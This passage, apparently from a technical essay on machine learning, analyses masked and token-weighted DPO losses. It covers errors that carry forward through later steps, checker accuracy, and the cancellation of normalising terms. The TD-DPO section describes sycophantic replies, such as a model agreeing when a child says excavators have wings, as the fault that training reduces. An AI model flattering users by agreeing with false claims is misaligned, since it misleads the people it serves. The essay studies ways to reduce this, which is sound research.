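A mask can do harm even if it removes all the incorrect components, and only those, from the loss. The incorrect components stay in the context, so the model learns to write the correct ones after them.

### Text that follows a mistake

If an answer has ten components and the model independently gets each one right 80% of the time, about 55% of the right components come after at least one wrong one. The effect of training on these components depends on how they relate to the earlier mistake. "She died in 1934" is unrelated to the false sentence about uranium, so training on it after that sentence does no harm. It may even help the model give the right date regardless of what it wrote before.

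In reasoning, each step usually depends on earlier ones. Suppose Anna pays 20 euros for something that costs 12 and keeps half the change. The change should be 8 euros, but a solution contains the step "20 − 12 = 7". The solution could continue in three ways.

| Next step | Follows from the text so far | Agrees with the true solution | What training on it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 | Yes | No | Carrying the mistake forward |
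| 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | No | Yes | Contradicting the previous line |
| 12 + 7 is only 19, so the change is 8, and 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes | Recovering from the mistake |

A checker that tests only whether a step follows from the text so far accepts "7 ÷ 2 = 3.5", and one that only compares steps with a reference solution accepts "8 ÷ 2 = 4". If a step had to pass both checks, only the explicit correction would remain, but a weak model may seldom write one. Checkers for factual prose usually compare each sentence with a document, not with the rest of the answer. They would accept "Polonium was the first element she discovered" right after "She discovered uranium", and the model would learn to contradict itself.

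An example in *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that recovery can be rare. The question says that it was 1 September 2021 a week ago and asks for the date 24 hours later. The model misread it and gave a wrong answer in six steps. The researchers then had the model generate new continuations from each step. Some from the second step reached the right answer, but none from the third step onward did. None from the first step did either, although the second step was itself one of its possible continuations, so there were probably too few samples to conclude much.

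The simplest remedy is to train only on the right components that come before the first mistake. If an answer has ten components, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, this keeps about 45% of the right ones on average. Two other remedies are to correct the mistake in the text and to start both samples from the same correct beginning. Yu and colleagues take the second approach, restarting from the step that most increased the estimated chance of success and pairing a good continuation with a bad one.

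### Shared text with no weight

Masks based on comparing two answers give no weight to the text the answers share. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, found that a milder weighting worked better. They trained models to play the therapist in conversations with autistic children. A sycophantic model agrees when a child says that excavators have wings, and goes along when the child changes the subject. The main measure, the non-sycophancy rate, is the percentage of replies to 182 test prompts that GPT-4.1 judged to avoid both faults.

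GPT-4.1 created the training pairs by rewriting a model's replies with as few changes as possible, turning sycophantic replies into good ones and good ones into sycophantic ones. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912. TD-DPO gives tokens in the rejected reply a weight of 2 if they differ from the preferred reply and 0.5 if the two replies share them. Tokens in the preferred reply keep their ordinary weights.

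The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the same reply.

| Training | Weight of shared tokens (preferred, rejected) | Non-sycophancy rate | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 58.24% | 0.98% |
| Standard DPO | 1, 1 | 86.81% | 4.13% |
| Strict mask | 0, 0 | 87.91% | 0.45% |
| Both replies reweighted | 0.5, 0.5 | 90.11% | 1.41% |
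| Only the preferred reply reweighted | 0.5, 1 | 80.77% | 5.28% |
| TD-DPO | 1, 0.5 | 92.31% | 0.33% |

Lai and colleagues explain the strict mask's lower score by saying that shared tokens anchor the model to the language it learned in supervised fine-tuning. A derivation in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. In this weighted version of DPO, a token's weight also scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the model can drift more freely on tokens with low weights. At a weight of zero there is no penalty, and training on the other tokens can change the model's probabilities for the shared tokens as a side effect.

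The experiment only weakly supports this explanation. The 4.4-point difference between the strict mask and TD-DPO amounts to eight replies, and the mask still did slightly better than standard DPO, with far less repetition. TD-DPO also leaves the preferred reply's weights unchanged, unlike the mask, so a fairer comparison is with the version that uses weights of 0.5 and 2 in both replies. That version avoided sycophancy in four more replies than the mask but repeated itself three times as much.

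The repetition figures fit a different explanation, the balance between pushing shared tokens up in the preferred reply and down in the rejected one. TD-DPO pushes them up twice as strongly as it pushes them down, and it had the least repetition. Reweighting only the preferred reply reverses that balance and led to the most repetition. The end-of-reply marker is probably among the tokens affected, since both replies end with it and identical text after a difference tends to lose probability. A model that fails to stop can easily start repeating itself. Lai and colleagues found that standard DPO made the model much less likely to stop where a reference reply ends, whereas TD-DPO hardly changed this.

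Raising the probability of shared text on balance is reasonable when an expert has checked the pairs. When both answers are samples from a weak model, TD-DPO would reinforce the errors they share, as GAW-PO does. A safer variant would give a small weight only to shared components that a checker accepts.

### What happens to the derivation

When the loss covers only part of an answer, the normalising terms that cancel in ordinary DPO can remain, as the token-level derivation by Rafailov and colleagues shows. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and all the text before token $y_t$. For the best model $\pi^*$,

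$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $r$ is the token's reward and $V(s)$ is roughly the total future reward that the best model can expect from $s$, after the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Adding this up over a component $c$ that begins at $s$ and ends at $s'$ gives

$$\beta\rho^*(c)=r(c)+V(s')-V(s).$$

For a complete answer, $s$ is the prompt and no reward remains at the end, so $V(s')=0$. Two answers to the same prompt have the same $V(s)$, so it cancels and leaves the difference in their rewards. For components in the middle of two different answers, all four values of $V$ can differ, so they may not cancel.

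Suppose the preferred sample's component is right and has a reward of 1, with $V=3$ before it and $V=2$ after it. The rejected sample's component is wrong and has a reward of 0, with $V=1$ both before and after. Both log-ratios are then zero, so the best model writes each component as often as the reference model does. A masked loss would still push the two log-ratios apart. The mismatch arises because a log-ratio measures how much better a component is than what the reference model would usually write at that point, and a right component need not be better than usual.

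Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) meet the same obstacle in *CHiP*, with models that describe pictures. The normalising terms after the preferred and rejected beginnings differ, so they don't cancel. The researchers therefore keep the loss on whole answers and add a second loss that gives extra weight to segments where the answers differ, a penalty based on the KL divergence at each token, and a loss that compares pictures. Without the segment loss, the share of descriptions that mentioned objects not in the picture rose from 4.9% to 8.6%, so a segment loss can be useful even without an exact derivation.

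*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes removing these terms from a DPO loss guided by token rewards as an open problem. Its solution treats the text before each token as if it came from a fixed dataset, although the model being trained would write that text itself. Huang and colleagues instead define a weighted probability for the whole answer, so that a single normalising term cancels, but the result describes only a near-optimal model. Their derivation also needs the same rule to assign weights to every possible answer. The correctness mask doesn't meet this requirement, because it keeps right components in one sample and wrong components in the other.

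Several conditions restore the link to the best model:

- Both texts start from the same point and continue to the end of the answer. The pairs of Yu and colleagues meet this condition. Step-DPO's pairs start from the same point but stop after one step, so the values of $V$ after that step remain.
- The components are independent and come in the same order. The value of $V$ after a component then doesn't depend on whether the component was right, so it is the same in both samples and cancels. Circuit signals with no shared code come closest to this.
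- The checker judges how good a choice was compared with the best available one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) builds a loss for segments on such judgements, which already include the effect on future reward.

The last condition requires a checker to do much more than decide whether a sentence is true. *SP3O* (2026) points out that the checker must know or be able to estimate the advantage of each choice, meaning how that choice changes the expected future reward. Yu and colleagues estimate this by sampling continuations, but their estimate applies to the current model, not the best one. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) warns that treating segments from a weaker model as if they were optimal leads to poor learning. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that when two texts start from the same point and run to the end, judging them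 by reward gives the same preferences as judging them by comparison with the best choice. This holds for text because adding a token always changes the context in the same, predictable way.

Standard DPO is also not guaranteed to find the best model in practice, because its derivation assumes that the model can adjust the probability of each answer freely, which no real network can. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The model in the example has a single adjustable number, and raising the probability of the second-best answer always lowers that of the best. If most comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, DPO raises the second-best answer's probability, even with unlimited and accurately sampled preferences. For instance, if that probability rises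 from 33% to 51%, the best answer's falls from 33% to 19% and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. The masked loss's lack of a guarantee is therefore a reason to test it, but not a strong reason to prefer the standard loss.

### Components that are right only together

Some components work separately but not together. Suppose a task asks for one function that saves a price in euros and another that loads it again. A developer has two correct reference programs. One stores cents and converts them back on loading, while the other stores euros throughout. The model writes:

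```
def save(price):
  return round(price * 100)

def load(stored):
  return stored
```

The `save` function matches the first reference program and `load` matches the second, so a checker that accepts either version of each function marks both as correct. A correctness mask would therefore keep the whole program, even though saving 19.99 and then loading it returns 1999.

The same problem could arise even if each preferred program is consistent in its units. In some samples, `save` correctly stores cents, and the mask excludes `load` from the loss because of an unrelated fault. In others, `load` correctly expects euros, and the mask excludes `save`. The masked code stays in the context, so the model can still learn which versions of `save` and `load` belong together. But if it learned the two functions independently, and both conventions were equally common, half its programs would fail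 even though each function was correct by itself.

Testing the two functions together as one component prevents this, but fewer components then pass. If each function is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, both are right only 64% of the time. In circuits, it can be similarly unclear where one component ends when signals share code. Developers can also test the whole program and use the mask only when that test fails, but they would still need to check that the components they keep are compatible.

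Keeping a loss on whole answers may help, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. Fu and colleagues report a score meant to measure whether a model's answers about a picture are logically consistent. For the LLaVA model, this score was 28.3% after standard DPO and 26.0% after CHiP, although overall accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5%. They suggest that the extra objectives draw training away from consistency. For a second model, Muffin, the consistency score rose from 23.4% to 24.9%. Because CHiP adds several losses at once, these results are weak evidence about the effect of the segment loss alone.

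### How accurate the checker has to be

A checker can accept a wrong component or reject a right one. Let $e$ be the share of components in the preferred samples that are wrong, $f$ the share of those that the checker accepts (its false-positive rate), and $m$ the share of right components that it rejects. Among the components that a correctness mask keeps in preferred samples, the share that is wrong is

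$$\frac{ef}{ef+(1-e)(1-m)}.$$

The mask also removes some correct components, so the share of errors alone doesn't show whether the mask helps. The table includes a net score, which is the number of correct components that training pushes up minus the number of wrong ones it pushes up, per 100 components in the preferred samples. The checker rejects 10% of correct components throughout.

| Wrong components accepted | Errors among kept components, if 40% are wrong | Net score | Errors among kept components, if 10% are wrong | Net score |
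|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 40% | 20 | 10% | 80 |
| 0% | 0% | 54 | 0% | 81 |
| 10% | 7% | 50 | 1% | 80 |
| 30% | 18% | 42 | 4% | 78 |
| 50% | 27% | 34 | 6% | 76 |
| 90% | 40% | 18 | 10% | 72 |

When 40% of components are wrong, the mask has the advantage until the checker accepts 85% of errors. When 10% are wrong, the mask loses its advantage once the checker accepts 10% of errors. Masking is therefore most useful for weak models, and with an imperfect checker it can make results worse for strong ones.

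By this measure, the mask helps in the preferred samples if more than half of the components it drops are actually wrong. The grader that Amatya and colleagues used for factual claims would meet this threshold, since most of the claims it rejected were wrong. The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If reinforcing a false statement does three times as much harm as losing a true one, the mask helps when more than a quarter of the dropped components are wrong.

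A checker that is too strict marks some true statements in the rejected samples as false, so training makes them less likely. This could contribute to the loss of facts after sentence masking. The contrast mask is more exposed to checker errors because it depends on two labels for each component. Suppose components are right 80% of the time, independently in the two samples, and the checker mislabels 10% of right components and 10% of wrong ones. Then the preferred version is right and the rejected one wrong in only about 67% of the contrasts the mask keeps. In about 30%, both versions are right, and training makes the rejected one less likely for no reason. In fewer than 1%, the preferred version is wrong and the rejected one right.

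These calculations assume that the checker's mistakes are random. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose the checker always marks a certain error as correct, and that error appears in 40% of both preferred and rejected samples. Standard DPO raises the error's probability as often as it lowers it, so the effects largely cancel. The correctness mask keeps the error in the loss for preferred samples but drops it for rejected ones, so training raises its probability in 40 of every 100 pairs and never lowers it. In this case the mask does worse than the standard loss, however accurate the checker is on other errors.

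ConfPO, a method that trains only on tokens the model finds relatively unlikely, did worse than standard DPO on all three models tested. On one of them, its non-sycophancy rate was 70.3%, compared with 86.8% for standard DPO. Lai and colleagues think this is partly because the tokens ConfPO selects are a poor match for those that actually differ between good and sycophantic replies. The overlap had an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a random selection of the same size.

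Adding a second checker and keeping only the components both accept does not always help. Suppose each checker accepts 30% of wrong components and 90% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both will then accept 9% of the wrong components and 81% of the right ones. Per 100 components, the number of right ones kept minus the number of wrong ones kept rises from 42 to 45 when 40% of components are wrong, but falls from 78 to 72 when 10% are.

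An easier precaution is to have people inspect a sample of the dropped components before training and count how many are really wrong. This would show whether the checker is too strict, but it would not reveal the errors the checker misses, because those are in the components it keeps. Finding them requires also sampling the kept components and judging them by a different method, such as formal equivalence checking for circuits that have passed simulation.
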